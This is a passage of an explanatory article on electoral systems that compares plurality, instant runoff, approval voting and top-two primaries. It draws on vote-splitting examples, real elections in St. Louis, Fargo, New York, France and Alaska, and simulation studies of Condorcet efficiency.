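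Under the Borda count the figure was 13.9%, because similar candidates can help each other. In Goto's example, three of five voters prefer Y to X, and Y wins. If a clone of X joins and every voter ranks it just below X, X beats Y by 7 points to 6. So a rule that avoids vote splitting can instead reward a party for running extra candidates.

Neither set of results includes approval voting. Green-Armytage left it out because he expected it to be at most minimally vulnerable, and he notes that it is not vulnerable at all if voters judge each candidate against everyone who might have run. But his tests of strategic voting used the above-average rule. If voters calculate that average only from the candidates who are running, a loser's presence can matter, as the example with S shows. How often this happens is unknown, so the missing figures can't be assumed to be zero.

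The model probably overstates vote splitting under plurality. Its voters never abandon a weak candidate, but many real plurality voters do, which reduces vote splitting even when no candidate withdraws. The model also gives candidates random, fixed positions, so parties can't screen them and candidates can't move away from a crowded part of the spectrum.

### Primaries, pacts and withdrawals

Green-Armytage sees party primaries as an organised form of strategic exit. Like-minded people form a party, hold a vote to choose one candidate and ask the rest to leave the race. Under plurality this can easily decide the election. A party has less reason to do it under instant runoff, as long as its supporters rank all of its candidates.

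A primary can also eliminate the candidate who would have won the election. In the centre example, suppose Centre and Right agree to let their 60 supporters choose between them. Right wins 35 to 25 and then loses to Left 47 to 53. The two camps could have beaten Left only if Right had withdrawn, and polls of each candidate against Left would have shown this.

Parties sometimes overrule a primary because of the polls. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (Cechlárová and Schlotter, 2026) describes how Małgorzata Kidawa-Błońska won the primary of Poland's Civic Platform for the 2020 presidential election. After her support dropped sharply, the party replaced her with Rafał Trzaskowski, who lost the election.

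Candidates sometimes withdraw to help another candidate. In France in 2017, the centrist François Bayrou left the presidential race to help Emmanuel Macron, who reached the second round. The Green candidate Yannick Jadot withdrew to help the Socialist Benoît Hamon, who still missed the second round. In Turkey in 2023, six opposition parties united behind Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu and lost. Uniting can't help a group too small to win, and supporters don't always follow the candidate who withdraws.

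The French and Turkish elections used two rounds. In Green-Armytage's simulations, this system falls between plurality and instant runoff. With nine candidates, a losing candidate could gain by withdrawing in 26.7% of the simulated two-round elections.

No reform based on ranked ballots can completely remove the pressure on candidates to withdraw. Cechlárová and Schlotter summarise a 2001 theorem by Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton, which covers rules that always elect a candidate whom every voter puts first. Under any such rule except a dictatorship, if no candidate is also a voter, some candidate will do better in some elections by staying out. The theorem is a counterpart for candidates of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voters.

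Green-Armytage notes that the 2001 theorem does not apply to approval voting, because approval ballots are not rankings. A party could safely run two candidates under approval voting if its supporters approved both. But a party that fears a Burr dilemma still has a reason to choose one of them before the election.

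## Crowded primaries and first rounds: who advances under each rule

Party primaries reduce vote splitting by leaving each party with one candidate. Some places instead put every candidate on a single first-round ballot. In a **top-two primary**, which California uses for state and congressional offices, the two candidates with the most votes advance to a final election, even if they belong to the same party. French presidential elections work the same way, except that a candidate with more than half of the first-round vote wins outright. In both systems, a group of voters that splits its votes among several candidates can end up with none of them in the final election.

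### The arithmetic of two places

Suppose 55% of voters belong to a Blue bloc and 45% to a Gold bloc, and every voter prefers all of their own bloc's candidates to all of the other's. Five Blue candidates and two Gold candidates run, and each bloc divides evenly. If voters can mark only one name, each Blue candidate gets 11% and each Gold candidate 22.5%. The two Gold candidates advance to the final, although a majority of voters prefer any of the five eliminated candidates to either of them.

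Even a much bigger majority can lose both places this way. If a bloc with share s of the vote divides evenly among n candidates, and everyone else divides evenly between two, those two both advance when

s/n < (1 − s)/2, which is the same as s < n/(n + 2).

A bloc with three candidates therefore needs more than 60% of the vote to be safe, and one with five needs more than 71%.

Blue voters can prevent this by concentrating their votes. If 23 of the 55 vote for one candidate, that candidate finishes ahead of both Gold rivals. If 46 split equally between two candidates, both advance. Gold voters can always secure one place by uniting behind a single candidate, because two rivals can't both beat someone who has more than a third of the vote.

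Approval voting lets Blue voters support several of their candidates without agreeing on one, but the result depends on how many they mark.

| How voters mark their ballots | Each Blue candidate | Each Gold candidate | Finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone marks one name | 11% | 22.5% | Two Gold |
| Everyone marks two names | 22% | 45% | Two Gold |
| Blue voters mark three, Gold voters one | 33% | 22.5% | Two Blue |
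| Everyone marks their whole bloc | 55% | 45% | Two Blue |

If Gold voters mark both of their candidates, voters in an evenly divided Blue bloc need to mark more than four names each, on average, for the Blue candidates to overtake the Gold ones. Voters marked fewer than that in all the public elections described below. But real blocs rarely divide so evenly. If each Blue voter marks a favourite and the Blue candidate leading the polls, that leader gets 55% and reaches the final, probably against a Gold candidate.

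Instant runoff needs no separate first round. If Blue voters rank all five of their candidates, officials eliminate three of them in turn, and the remaining two have 27.5% each against 22.5% for each Gold candidate. One Gold candidate is eliminated next, then one Blue, and the last Blue candidate beats the last Gold one 55 to 45. Blue still wins if exhausted ballots take away fewer than 10 of its 55 percentage points.

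Alaska combines the two approaches. Voters mark one name in an open primary, and the top four candidates go on to an instant-runoff election. In the example, both Gold candidates and two of the Blue ones would advance, and a Blue candidate would win. But a candidate can reach a four-person final with a very small share of the vote. In *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, Percival (2026) reports that critics complain that little-known candidates advance with minimal support. Alaska's 2026 Senate ballot included two men named Dan Sullivan, one of them the incumbent.

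### Are one-sided finals a fault?

Both one-sided finals leave a large group of voters without a candidate. If two Gold candidates reach the final, one of them takes office against the wishes of 55% of voters. If two Blue candidates do, a Blue candidate wins, as would also happen in a final between the blocs if everyone voted on bloc lines. Gold voters may even gain some influence, since the 45 Gold voters can decide which finalist wins if Blue voters split 30 to 25.

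The all-Blue final is open to objection because real voters don't stick so firmly to their blocs. Some Blue voters might prefer a moderate Gold candidate to either Blue finalist, but they can't elect one who isn't in the final. Gold voters may also see no point in turning out. A well-organised bloc could run two nearly identical candidates and ask its supporters to mark both, leaving very little to decide in the second round. Under choose-one voting, those two candidates would take votes from each other.

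Which result is better depends partly on the purpose of the first round. An all-Blue final is reasonable if the aim is to find the two candidates with the widest support. It fails if the aim is to give voters a choice between the main camps, and a choose-one ballot does better at that when the camps run similar numbers of candidates. The all-Gold final seems to serve neither aim, nor any other obvious one.

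### Choose-one first rounds in California, St. Louis and France

California's primary for governor on 2 June 2026 had 61 candidates. The two who advanced got 28% and 24.6% of the vote, according to *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026), a press release from California Approves, which campaigns for approval voting. The other 47% or so went to eliminated candidates. The group argues, correctly, that a choose-one ballot can't distinguish an unwanted candidate from one whose support was divided. But this also means the ballots can't show whether any eliminated candidate had wider support than the finalists.

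The Democratic primary used to decide who became mayor of St. Louis, because the general election was a formality. Lyda Krewson won it in 2017 with 32%, against 30% for Tishaura Jones and 18% for Lewis Reed, according to MCI Maps' *"Approval Voting" in the St. Louis Mayoral Election* (2021). The Center for Election Science attributes her win to vote splitting. Krewson, who is white, was the only major candidate from the south of the city, while four came from the north, and 68% of voters chose black candidates.

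This explanation assumes that most people who voted for one black candidate would have preferred another to Krewson. That seems likely, and a modest majority would have been enough. If Reed's voters alone had chosen again between Krewson and Jones, Jones would have needed about 56% of them to win. But Reed was more moderate than Jones, so some of his supporters may have preferred Krewson.

Sixteen candidates ran in the first round of France's 2002 presidential election. Jacques Chirac, the conservative incumbent, got 19.9%, Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right 16.9% and the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, 16.2%. Jospin missed the second round by fewer than 200,000 votes, while Christiane Taubira, one of several other candidates on the left, received about 660,000. Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82% of the vote. In 2022 the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon missed the second round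 by about 420,000 votes, while the Communist Fabien Roussel received about 800,000.

Such sums, done afterwards, don't prove that a withdrawal would have changed the finalists, because some of Taubira's and Roussel's voters would have stayed at home or chosen someone else. But Jospin needed a net gain of less than a third of Taubira's vote to reach the runoff.

### St. Louis with approval ballots

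In 2020, St. Louis voters replaced party primaries with a single nonpartisan primary. Voters mark as many names as they like in March, and the top two candidates advance to an April runoff. The city has chosen a mayor this way twice, in 2021 and 2025. The 2021 figures come from *St Louis, MO Mayor* on approval.vote, a website that reports on approval elections, and the 2025 figures come from the site's later report, *St. Louis, MO Mayor*.

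| | 2021 primary | 2025 primary |
|---|---|---|
| First | Tishaura Jones, 57.0% | Cara Spencer, 68.2% |
| Second | Cara Spencer, 46.4% | Tishaura Jones, 33.2% |
| Third | Lewis Reed, 38.6% | Michael Butler, 24.9% |
| Fourth | Andrew Jones, 14.4% | Andrew Jones, 13.6% |
| Ballots | 44,571 | 34,945 |
| Marks per ballot | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Supporters' comparison of the 57% and 68% with Krewson's 32% is misleading because an approval voter can add to several candidates' percentages. The four percentages for 2021 add up to 156. A candidate can therefore have a much higher percentage under approval voting without being more popular. Still, more than half of voters approved of Tishaura Jones in 2021 and of Spencer in 2025, which a choose-one ballot could not have shown.

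The 2021 result resembles the one-sided final. MCI Maps describes Jones and Spencer as the most progressive of the four candidates, and both advanced ahead of two more moderate ones. But voters in the final didn't divide along ideological lines. Jones narrowly won a racially polarised contest, with her strongest support in the mainly black north and Spencer's in the whiter south.

Voters in the whiter wards had also marked more names in the primary. MCI Maps suggests that some voters in black wards may have rejected approval voting or disliked the other candidates. Voters who marked only Jones gave up any say in whether she faced Spencer or Reed. Before the 2020 referendum, the city's African American Aldermanic Caucus had opposed approval voting, arguing that it would create false consensus candidates, whose main aim was to alienate few people.

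According to the individual ballot records for 2025, about 67% of voters marked one name, 26% marked two, 6% three and 0.4% all four. The next table shows how the candidates' supporters overlapped, where a supporter is anyone who marked that candidate.

| Supporters of | Marked nobody else | Also marked Spencer | Also marked Tishaura Jones | Also marked Butler | Also marked Andrew Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
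| Spencer | 61.2% | | 13.1% | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| Tishaura Jones | 58.0% | 26.9% | | 20.1% | 4.3% |
| Butler | 15.6% | 60.6% | 26.9% | | 25.1% |
| Andrew Jones | 16.9% | 67.1% | 10.4% | 45.7% | |

The figures for voters who marked nobody else fit the leader-rule pattern already described for St. Louis.

*St. Louis 2025 Mayoral Election*, a page on the voting-methods site Electorama, lists how many voters cast each possible combination of marks. Tishaura Jones finished second, 2,911 marks ahead of Butler. A fairly small change in how Spencer's supporters voted could have changed her opponent in the final. Of those supporters, 16,165 marked neither Jones nor Butler, and if about 18% of them had also marked Butler, he would have advanced instead of Jones.

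Approval ballots don't record first choices, so the records can't show exactly who would have advanced on a choose-one ballot. If each person had voted for someone they approved, Spencer would have had between 41.7% and 68.2% of the vote, Tishaura Jones between 19.3% and 33.2%, and Butler between 3.9% and 24.9%. In that case Spencer would have advanced whatever the first choices were. Jones very probably would have too, although the ballots don't rule out Butler. Electorama also reports an instant-runoff count, but it made up the rankings by assuming that every voter preferred whichever of their approved candidates had the fewest approvals overall.

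The April final provides a partial check on the March ballots. In March, 20,701 voters marked Spencer but not Tishaura Jones, and 8,487 marked Jones but not Spencer, so Spencer had 71% of the voters who marked only one of the two. She won the final with 64.1%, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*, so the March ballots overstated her margin. About 50,000 people voted in April, 43% more than in March, so the electorates differed.

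The comptroller primary on the same day had three candidates for two places, so it could eliminate only one. approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* shows that Celeste Metcalf was eliminated with 25.4%, while the finalists had 49.6% and 48.0%. It also shows that 79.8% of voters marked one name.

These elections are a poor guide to how people would vote if approval voting filled an office in one round. Marking a second candidate in March is less risky for a St. Louis voter than it would be in a single round, because the voter can still choose the favourite over that candidate in April if both advance. A voter who is sure the favourite will advance can also use a second mark to help pick the favourite's opponent, including a weak one. The runoff protects the majority from some bad first-round outcomes, so people may vote less carefully in that round.

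### French experiments with approval ballots

Researchers in France have avoided one of these problems by asking people to fill in an approval ballot just after voting in the official first round. In 2002 Laslier and the economist Karine Van der Straeten did this in Orsay, near Paris, and in the small town of Gy-les-Nonains. About 2,600 voters took part and marked an average of 3.15 of the sixteen candidates. After the researchers adjusted the results for political differences between these towns and the rest of the country, Chirac and Jospin finished in the top two, ahead of Le Pen.

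Other teams, some including Laslier, repeated the exercise at later presidential elections. Participants in 2007 and 2012 approved between two and three candidates on average. In 2007 François Bayrou, a centrist who came third in the official count, finished in the top two in the approval vote. In 2012 François Hollande and Nicolas Sarkozy would have advanced to the second round under either rule, but Marine Le Pen, third in the official count, finished behind both Bayrou and Mélenchon in the approval vote.

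Approval voting therefore changed who advanced in some of these tests, but in others it changed only the order of the losing candidates. The candidates who gained tended to be second choices for many voters, while the Le Pens had strong support from a minority and few approvals from other voters.

The participants were volunteers in a handful of places, and their approval ballots had no effect on who won. Marking a second name could not hurt their favourite, which may be why they marked more names than voters in St. Louis did, though they also had many more candidates to choose from. The candidates had also campaigned under choose-one rules. If approval ballots had counted, Jospin would have had good reason to court supporters of the smaller left-wing parties, and those parties would have had to decide whether to encourage their supporters to mark a second name.

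### Fargo's elections

Fargo used approval voting without a runoff in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Its city commission contests filled two seats at once. The table uses figures from approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* reports for 2020, 2022 and 2024 and its *Fargo, ND Mayor* report for 2022.

| Election | Seats | Ballots | Marks per ballot | Winners' approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2020 | 2 | 18,805 | 2.3 | 55.3% and 52.6% |
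| Commission, 2022 | 2 | 15,090 | 3.1 | 42.5% and 38.7% |
| Mayor, 2022 | 1 | 15,090 | 1.6 | 64.6% |
| Commission, 2024 | 2 | 14,781 | 2.2 | 46.3% and 44.5% |

In 2022, Fargo voters marked about twice as many names for the commission as for mayor on the same day. The commission race had two seats and 15 named candidates, while the mayoral race had one seat and seven candidates. The mayoral figure is close to St. Louis's, so the higher commission figures are not evidence that Fargo's voters were unusually willing to approve several candidates.

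Fargo's winners under approval voting had much higher percentages than earlier winners, but part of the increase probably comes from how officials calculated them. The Associated Press' *North Dakota governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* compares winners on 18% and 16.5% in 2018 with winners on 46% and 44.5% in 2024. Voters in 2018 could mark two names and marked 1.6 on average, according to the Center for Election Science. If the 2018 percentages are shares of all marks, which the group says is how the state continued to report Fargo's results, the winners had the support of about 29% and 26% of voters. The rise by 2024 would then still be large, but smaller than the reported percentages suggest.

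The group also reports lower approval figures for 2020 than approval.vote does (44% and 42%, with 1.8 marks per ballot), possibly because it included ballots that left the commission race blank.

It's harder to say whether approval voting changed who won. In 2020 Tony Grindberg lost with 48.9%, less than four points behind the second winner, and the records don't show how many of the approvals for him or the two winners came from voters who liked that candidate best. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) notes that approval voting has been used only briefly in public elections, mostly in these two cities, and that statewide elections between parties might not follow the same pattern. Six contests for mayor or commission can't show how it would work in a primary with several well-funded candidates from each party.

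### New York's ranked primaries

New York City began using instant runoff in its party primaries in 2021, with no second election. In that year's Democratic primary for mayor, Eric Adams had 30.7% of first choices, Maya Wiley 21.4% and Kathryn Garcia 19.6%. A top-two primary with the same first choices would have sent Adams and Wiley to the final. Under instant runoff, Garcia passed Wiley by about 12,000 votes after Andrew Yang was eliminated and his ballots transferred, and Adams then narrowly beat Garcia in the last count.

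Adams had 50.4% in that count. Exhausted ballots made up 15% of the total, so he won with 43% of all the ballots cast. If the city had held a separate final between Adams and Garcia, the people whose ballots were exhausted could have chosen between them.

The 2025 primary was less close. Zohran Mamdani had 43.8% of first choices and Andrew Cuomo 36.1%, and after transfers Mamdani won 56.4% to 43.6%. Only about 5% of ballots were exhausted, so more than half of everyone who voted supported Mamdani. A top-two primary would have produced the same finalists.

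The share of exhausted ballots fell from 15% in 2021 to 5% in 2025 mostly because the 2025 race had two dominant candidates, not because voters had become much better at ranking. In 2021 about half of voters gave their first choice to someone other than the final two candidates, and about 30% of those ballots were exhausted. In 2025 only a fifth did so, and about a quarter of those ballots were exhausted.

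Smaller cities show a similar pattern. FairVote's *Election Day 2025* (2025) reports the share of voters who ranked a finalist first and the share whose ballots counted for a finalist in the end.

| City | Ranked a finalist first | Counted for a finalist in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 73% | 94% |
| St Paul | 79% | 93% |
| Fort Collins | 67% | 88% |
| Santa Fe | 59% | 87% |

Between a fifth and just over a third of the ballots that needed to transfer to a finalist did not. FairVote emphasises the ballots that did transfer, which would not have affected the choice between the finalists under plurality. How this compares with a separate runoff depends on turnout. More people voted in St. Louis's 2025 runoff than in its primary, but elsewhere turnout often falls between rounds, and people who stay at home have no say in the runoff.

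### Bans, initiatives and referendums

As of late 2026, American states and cities are moving in different directions on approval voting and ranked-choice voting. North Dakota's governor, Kelly Armstrong, signed a ban on both in April 2025, two years after his predecessor, Doug Burgum, vetoed a similar bill as state overreach. The bill's sponsor, Ben Koppelman, complained that Fargo's approval voting system favored "vanilla" candidates, while the city's mayor, Tim Mahoney, testified that 63.5% of Fargo's voters had chosen it (North Dakota Legislature, *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes*, 2025). In California, supporters of approval voting received permission in November 2026 to collect signatures for an initiative that would let voters mark any number of candidates in non-presidential primaries. They need 546,651 signatures and are aiming for the November 2028 ballot; the top two candidates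 would still advance (Winger, *California Initiative for Approval Voting*, 2026). Three cities voted on ranked ballots in November 2026. Longmont, Colorado, adopted them by 56.1% to 43.9%, and Honolulu rejected them by 50.5% to 40.6% (Mantell, *Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026*, 2026). Irvine, California, approved them with 52%, according to a statement from the winning campaign (Voter Choice Irvine, *Irvine Voters Approve Ranked Choice Voting, With 52% in Favor*, 2026). Irvine plans to start in 2028 if the cost stays below 0.23% of the city budget, and Longmont plans to start in 2029.

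## The Condorcet winner: when each rule elects the candidate who beats every rival

A split first round, or a single election under any of the three rules, can shut out a candidate whom most voters would have accepted. **Condorcet efficiency** measures how often a rule avoids this. It is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that candidate. The political scientist Samuel Merrill coined the term, according to Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting*. The measure is useful only if the Condorcet winner ought to win, which some theorists dispute.

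### Why the Condorcet winner might deserve to win

The usual argument for electing the Condorcet winner is that the candidate more voters prefer should win a two-way race, and that whether X is a better choice than Y should not depend on who else is running. If both premises are true, the Condorcet winner is a better choice than each rival. If a rival is elected instead, the majority who preferred the Condorcet winner to that rival can fairly complain that only the presence of other candidates stopped them.

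Critics of the majority premise say it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 51 voters rate W at 10, X at 9 and Y at 0, while 49 rate X at 10, Y at 5 and W at 0. W is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival 51 to 49, but X's ratings total 949 and W's only 510. Defenders can reply that the same complaint applies to every two-candidate election, where few people want to give up majority voting, and that voters would exaggerate if ballots counted intensity. The conflict may be rarer than the example suggests. *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2014) gives a condition on voters' utilities under which a Condorcet winner exists and also has the highest total, and shows that some plausible random processes almost always satisfy it in a large population.

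The premise about other candidates can be challenged on different grounds. A LessWrong post, *A re-interpretation of the normative foundations of majority*, argues that comparing candidates in pairs is only one way to extend majority rule beyond two candidates. One could also maximise average rank, median rank or the number of first choices. The premise also can't always be satisfied, because sometimes every candidate loses to another.

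Public elections seldom lack a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić (2026) found one in 536 of 538 American ranked elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections they examined in *BallotRank*. One exception was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, where Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Of 22,309 online polls, most of them far smaller than these elections, only 74% had a Condorcet winner.

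### The centre squeeze, and when a candidate is safe from it

A Condorcet winner who reaches the last two in an instant-runoff count always wins, so they can lose only by being eliminated earlier, as Centre is in the centre example.

Centre's weakness comes from having a rival on each side. Suppose voters' positions follow a bell curve, with Centre in the middle and Left and Right equally far out on either side. Centre's first choices come from voters closer to it than to either rival. If the rivals are 0.6 standard deviations from the middle, Centre gets 24% of first choices and each rival gets 38%, although Centre would beat either of them 62 to 38. If they are 1.2 standard deviations out, Centre gets 45% and wins. Centre has the fewest first choices when the rivals are closer than about 0.86 standard deviations and the most when they are farther out, so in this simple case fairly moderate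 rivals hurt Centre more than extreme ones do.

There is a level of support at which the danger disappears. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, proves that a Condorcet winner with more than a third of first choices always wins under instant runoff, however many candidates run. The argument is short:

- While three or more candidates remain, the one in last place has at most a third of the ballots still counting.
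- The Condorcet winner started with more than a third and can only gain ballots, so is never last.
- No rival can reach a majority earlier, because every ballot counting for that rival ranks them above the Condorcet winner, and a majority of such ballots would contradict the definition.
- The Condorcet winner therefore reaches the last two and wins.

With three candidates, a third of first choices is the lowest share that guarantees Centre survives the first count. If Left and Right have 34 first choices each and Centre has 32, Centre is eliminated. A candidate who meets Morton's condition is also a Super Condorcet Winner in Durand's sense, so no group of voters can overturn the result by voting strategically.

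Plurality has no such guarantee at any share below half. Suppose W has 45 first choices, X has 48 and Y has 7, and everyone who puts X or Y first ranks W second. W beats X 52 to 48 and Y 93 to 7, but plurality elects X. Instant runoff eliminates Y and elects W.

### Burlington and Alaska

Two American elections are the standard cases of a centre squeeze. In Burlington, Vermont, in March 2009, the Progressive mayor Bob Kiss ran for re-election against the Democrat Andy Montroll, the Republican Kurt Wright and two others. When three candidates remained, Wright had 3,294 ballots, Kiss 2,981 and Montroll 2,554, so Montroll was eliminated. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, Mary Peltola had 75,799 first choices, Sarah Palin 58,973 and Nick Begich 53,810. The ballot records show how each eliminated candidate would have done in one-on-one contests.

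| Election | Against the elected candidate | Against the other finalist | Actual final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington 2009 | Montroll 4,067, Kiss 3,477 | Montroll 4,597, Wright 3,668 | Kiss 4,313, Wright 4,061 |
| Alaska, August 2022 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 | Begich 101,217, Palin 63,618 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |

(Totals can differ by a few ballots, depending on how analysts treat skipped and repeated rankings.)

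Montroll had 28.9% of the ballots when he was eliminated and Begich had 28.5%, both below Morton's one-third threshold. Plurality would not have elected either of them, since Todd and Volić note that it would have chosen Wright in Burlington and Peltola in Alaska.

Palin's supporters could have prevented the Alaskan result by compromising. If at least 2,582 of the 34,049 who ranked Begich second had ranked him first, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

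Defenders of the result can point out that Begich's 87,859 was only 47% of all ballots, and that 21,272 voters ranked Palin alone and expressed no view between Begich and Peltola. But about 70% of those voters would have had to prefer Peltola, a Democrat, to reverse the comparison, which seems very unlikely.

### How often instant runoff misses

Burlington and Alaska are the only two elections in their American data where Todd and Volić name instant runoff as failing to elect the Condorcet winner, which would be two failures in 536. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) reports a higher failure rate, 1.1% of 419 elections, or four or five failures. In 228 of the 421 elections in its full set, one candidate had a majority of first choices, so plurality and instant runoff were almost certain to elect the Condorcet winner. Among the rest, the failure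 rate is about 2.4%.

The largest count comes from *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023), which recounts 1,171 elections with ballots cut to different lengths. Thirteen had no Condorcet winner. Instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner at every ballot length in 52 elections, and in seven more it failed with full-length ballots but not with some shorter ones. With full-length ballots, it therefore failed in 59 of the 1,158 elections that had a Condorcet winner, or 5.1%.

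All but 132 of those elections filled several seats, so the 5.1% is a poor guide to a race for mayor. In the 132 single-winner elections, instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner four times when voters could rank two candidates, once when they could rank three, and never when they could rank more. A reasonable estimate is therefore that it fails in about one in a hundred American single-winner elections, with the failures concentrated in races with three strong candidates.

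The closest comparison with plurality comes from *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), whose data include sports results and city rankings as well as votes. Instant runoff selected the Condorcet winner in 94% of cases and plurality in 88%. Both did worst on the city rankings, at 60% for instant runoff and 46% for plurality.

Instant runoff can never elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose to every rival head-to-head, because that candidate would also lose the final count (McCune and Wilson, 2026, *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*). Plurality and approval voting can elect one.

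### What sincere approval ballots can and must do

Approval voting has no single Condorcet efficiency for a given electorate, because voters with the same preferences can cast different sincere ballots. In *Approval voting, Condorcet's principle, and runoff elections*, Fishburn and Brams (1981) therefore ask whether voters can elect the Condorcet winner and whether they necessarily will.

Under approval voting, voters can provably always elect the Condorcet winner, if there is one, using ballots that are both sincere and admissible. No other single-round rule with unranked ballots always allows this.

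Suppose no voter is indifferent between candidates. Let x be the Condorcet winner, and let every voter mark x and everyone they like better, leaving x off only if x is their last choice. A rival y then gets a mark from exactly those who prefer y to x. Everyone who prefers x to y marks x, and they are the majority, so x wins. In the centre example, all 100 voters mark Centre.

Approval voting can elect a Condorcet winner that plurality misses. Suppose that, of five voters, one ranks x, a, b; two rank a, x, b; and two rank b, x, a. The Condorcet winner is x, which beats each rival 3 to 2. If everyone votes sincerely under plurality, x gets one vote and a and b get two each. Adding a runoff doesn't help, because it would be between a and b. Under approval voting, x wins if the other four voters also approve their second choice.

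But nothing makes them do so. Fishburn and Brams identify electorates where approval voting elects x whichever admissible ballots people cast. In one case, every voter has just two levels of preference and marks everyone in the upper one, so the difference between two candidates' totals equals the difference between the numbers of voters who prefer each one to the other. The result can also hold when only some voters have two levels. If two voters like x and y equally and put z last, one ranks x, z, y and one ranks z, x, y, then x gets at least three marks and no other candidate gets more than two.

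Any candidate whom approval voting must elect in this sense is a Condorcet winner. If plurality must elect a candidate, approval voting must elect that candidate too, but the reverse is not always true. Plurality with a runoff never guarantees that any particular candidate wins.

These guarantees are narrow. With three candidates and no voter indifferent between any of them, they cover x only if more than half the voters rank x first, and sometimes not even then. The comparison with the runoff is also a little unfair, because almost any first-round vote is admissible when there is a second round, including a vote for the voter's least-liked candidate. Fishburn and Brams accept that approval voting, unlike a runoff, might elect an obviously inferior candidate, but they think this is highly unlikely. Sightline, a research organisation in the north-western United States, considers the risk serious,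 because many voters may mark only their favourite in a race with three strong candidates.

### Laslier's theorem and Núñez's counterexample

Under approval voting, strategic voters might elect the Condorcet winner more often than sincere voters do. Laslier proved in 2006 that if voters in a large electorate follow the leader rule and the vote totals settle without ties, they elect the Condorcet winner.

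The proof starts from the settled totals, in which each rival's marks come from exactly the voters who prefer that rival to the winner. The winner's and runner-up's totals add up to the whole electorate, and the winner is ahead, so the runner-up has marks from fewer than half the voters. The other rivals have fewer still, so the winner beats every rival head-to-head.

Besides independent recording errors, Laslier assumes that voters agree on the expected order of finish and are never indifferent.

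In 2010 the economist Matías Núñez used a model by Roger Myerson to show that the result can fail if the uncertainty is instead about how many voters there are of each type.

| Share of voters | Ranking | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A, C, B | A |
| 39% | B, A, C | B |
| 46% | C, A, B | C and A |
| 5% | C, B, A | C and B |

A wins with 56%, ahead of C with 51% and B with 44%, even though a majority of voters rank C first. The 46% who rank C first and A second could elect C by not marking A. They would do this if they followed the leader rule, because A and C are the front-runners.

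In Myerson's model they don't, because they think A is more likely to tie with B than with C. Suppose about 10,000 people vote. A leads C by 500, but only 1,500 voters marked exactly one of the two, and random variation in their numbers typically shifts the gap by about 39, so the lead is 13 times the typical shift. A leads B by 1,200, but all 10,000 voters marked exactly one of those two, so the typical shift is 100 and the lead is only 12 times as large.

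Both ties are extremely unlikely, and the outcome depends on which is slightly more likely. Real voters face polling errors much larger than either kind of noise, so neither model is enough to predict what they would do.

### Simulated elections

Simulations avoid the shortage of real ballots, but their voters are invented. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, found that plurality did poorly, while approval voting and instant runoff had mixed but generally intermediate results. The table gives his percentages for electorates of 25 voters with random utilities, where approval voters mark every candidate they rate above their average rating.

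| Candidates | Plurality | Approval voting | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79 | 76 | 96 |
| 4 | 69 | 70 | 93 |
| 5 | 62 | 67 | 89 |
| 7 | 52 | 64 | 85 |
| 10 | 43 | 61 | 78 |

The open-source library *Election Simulator 3000* reproduces these results.

Random utilities make instant runoff look better than it is, because they leave no centrist candidate for rivals on either side to squeeze out. Accurate Democracy reprints figures that John Chamberlin and Michael Cohen published in 1978 for four candidates, four issues and 1,000 voters.

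| Voters' preferences | Plurality | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69 | 92 |
| Spatial, candidates close together | 27 | 32 |
| Spatial, candidates moderately spread | 33 | 60 |
| Spatial, candidates widely spread | 70 | 84 |

When the candidates bunch together, instant runoff misses the Condorcet winner two times in three, for the reason the bell-curve example gave.

The number of issues also matters. An election is always manipulable when a rule misses the Condorcet winner, so Green-Armytage's figures for the share of manipulable elections are upper limits on the share of misses. For instant runoff with three candidates, the limit is 3.1% with four issue dimensions and 17.1% with one.

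Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, simulated 100,000 elections, each with ten candidates, 100 voters and two dimensions. He recorded which rule picked the more central winner. This is a close substitute for Condorcet efficiency, since the most central candidate beats all others when voters are spread symmetrically. Approval voting picked a more central winner than instant runoff in 34,441 elections and a less central one in 26,481. Both did better than plurality.

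A second study of his suggests the opposite. He took only elections without a Condorcet winner and moved the voters slightly until one emerged. Before the move, instant runoff had elected that candidate in 28% of cases, plurality in 20% and approval voting in 10%, the same rate as drawing one of ten names at random. This is so hard to reconcile with the first study that a programming error seems possible.

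Newer studies mostly measure something other than how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) notes that Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit have revisited Merrill's simulations, but to measure total voter value. Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025), in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, simulated more than half a million US Senate elections from survey data. Plurality and instant runoff did worst of the eight rules on every measure, including how often they elected the candidate a majority preferred.

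That ranking is consistent with the real ballots. Several of the other rules are designed to elect the Condorcet winner, so a rule that fails to do so in one of a hundred real elections can still rank near the bottom.

### Why approval voting's score moves

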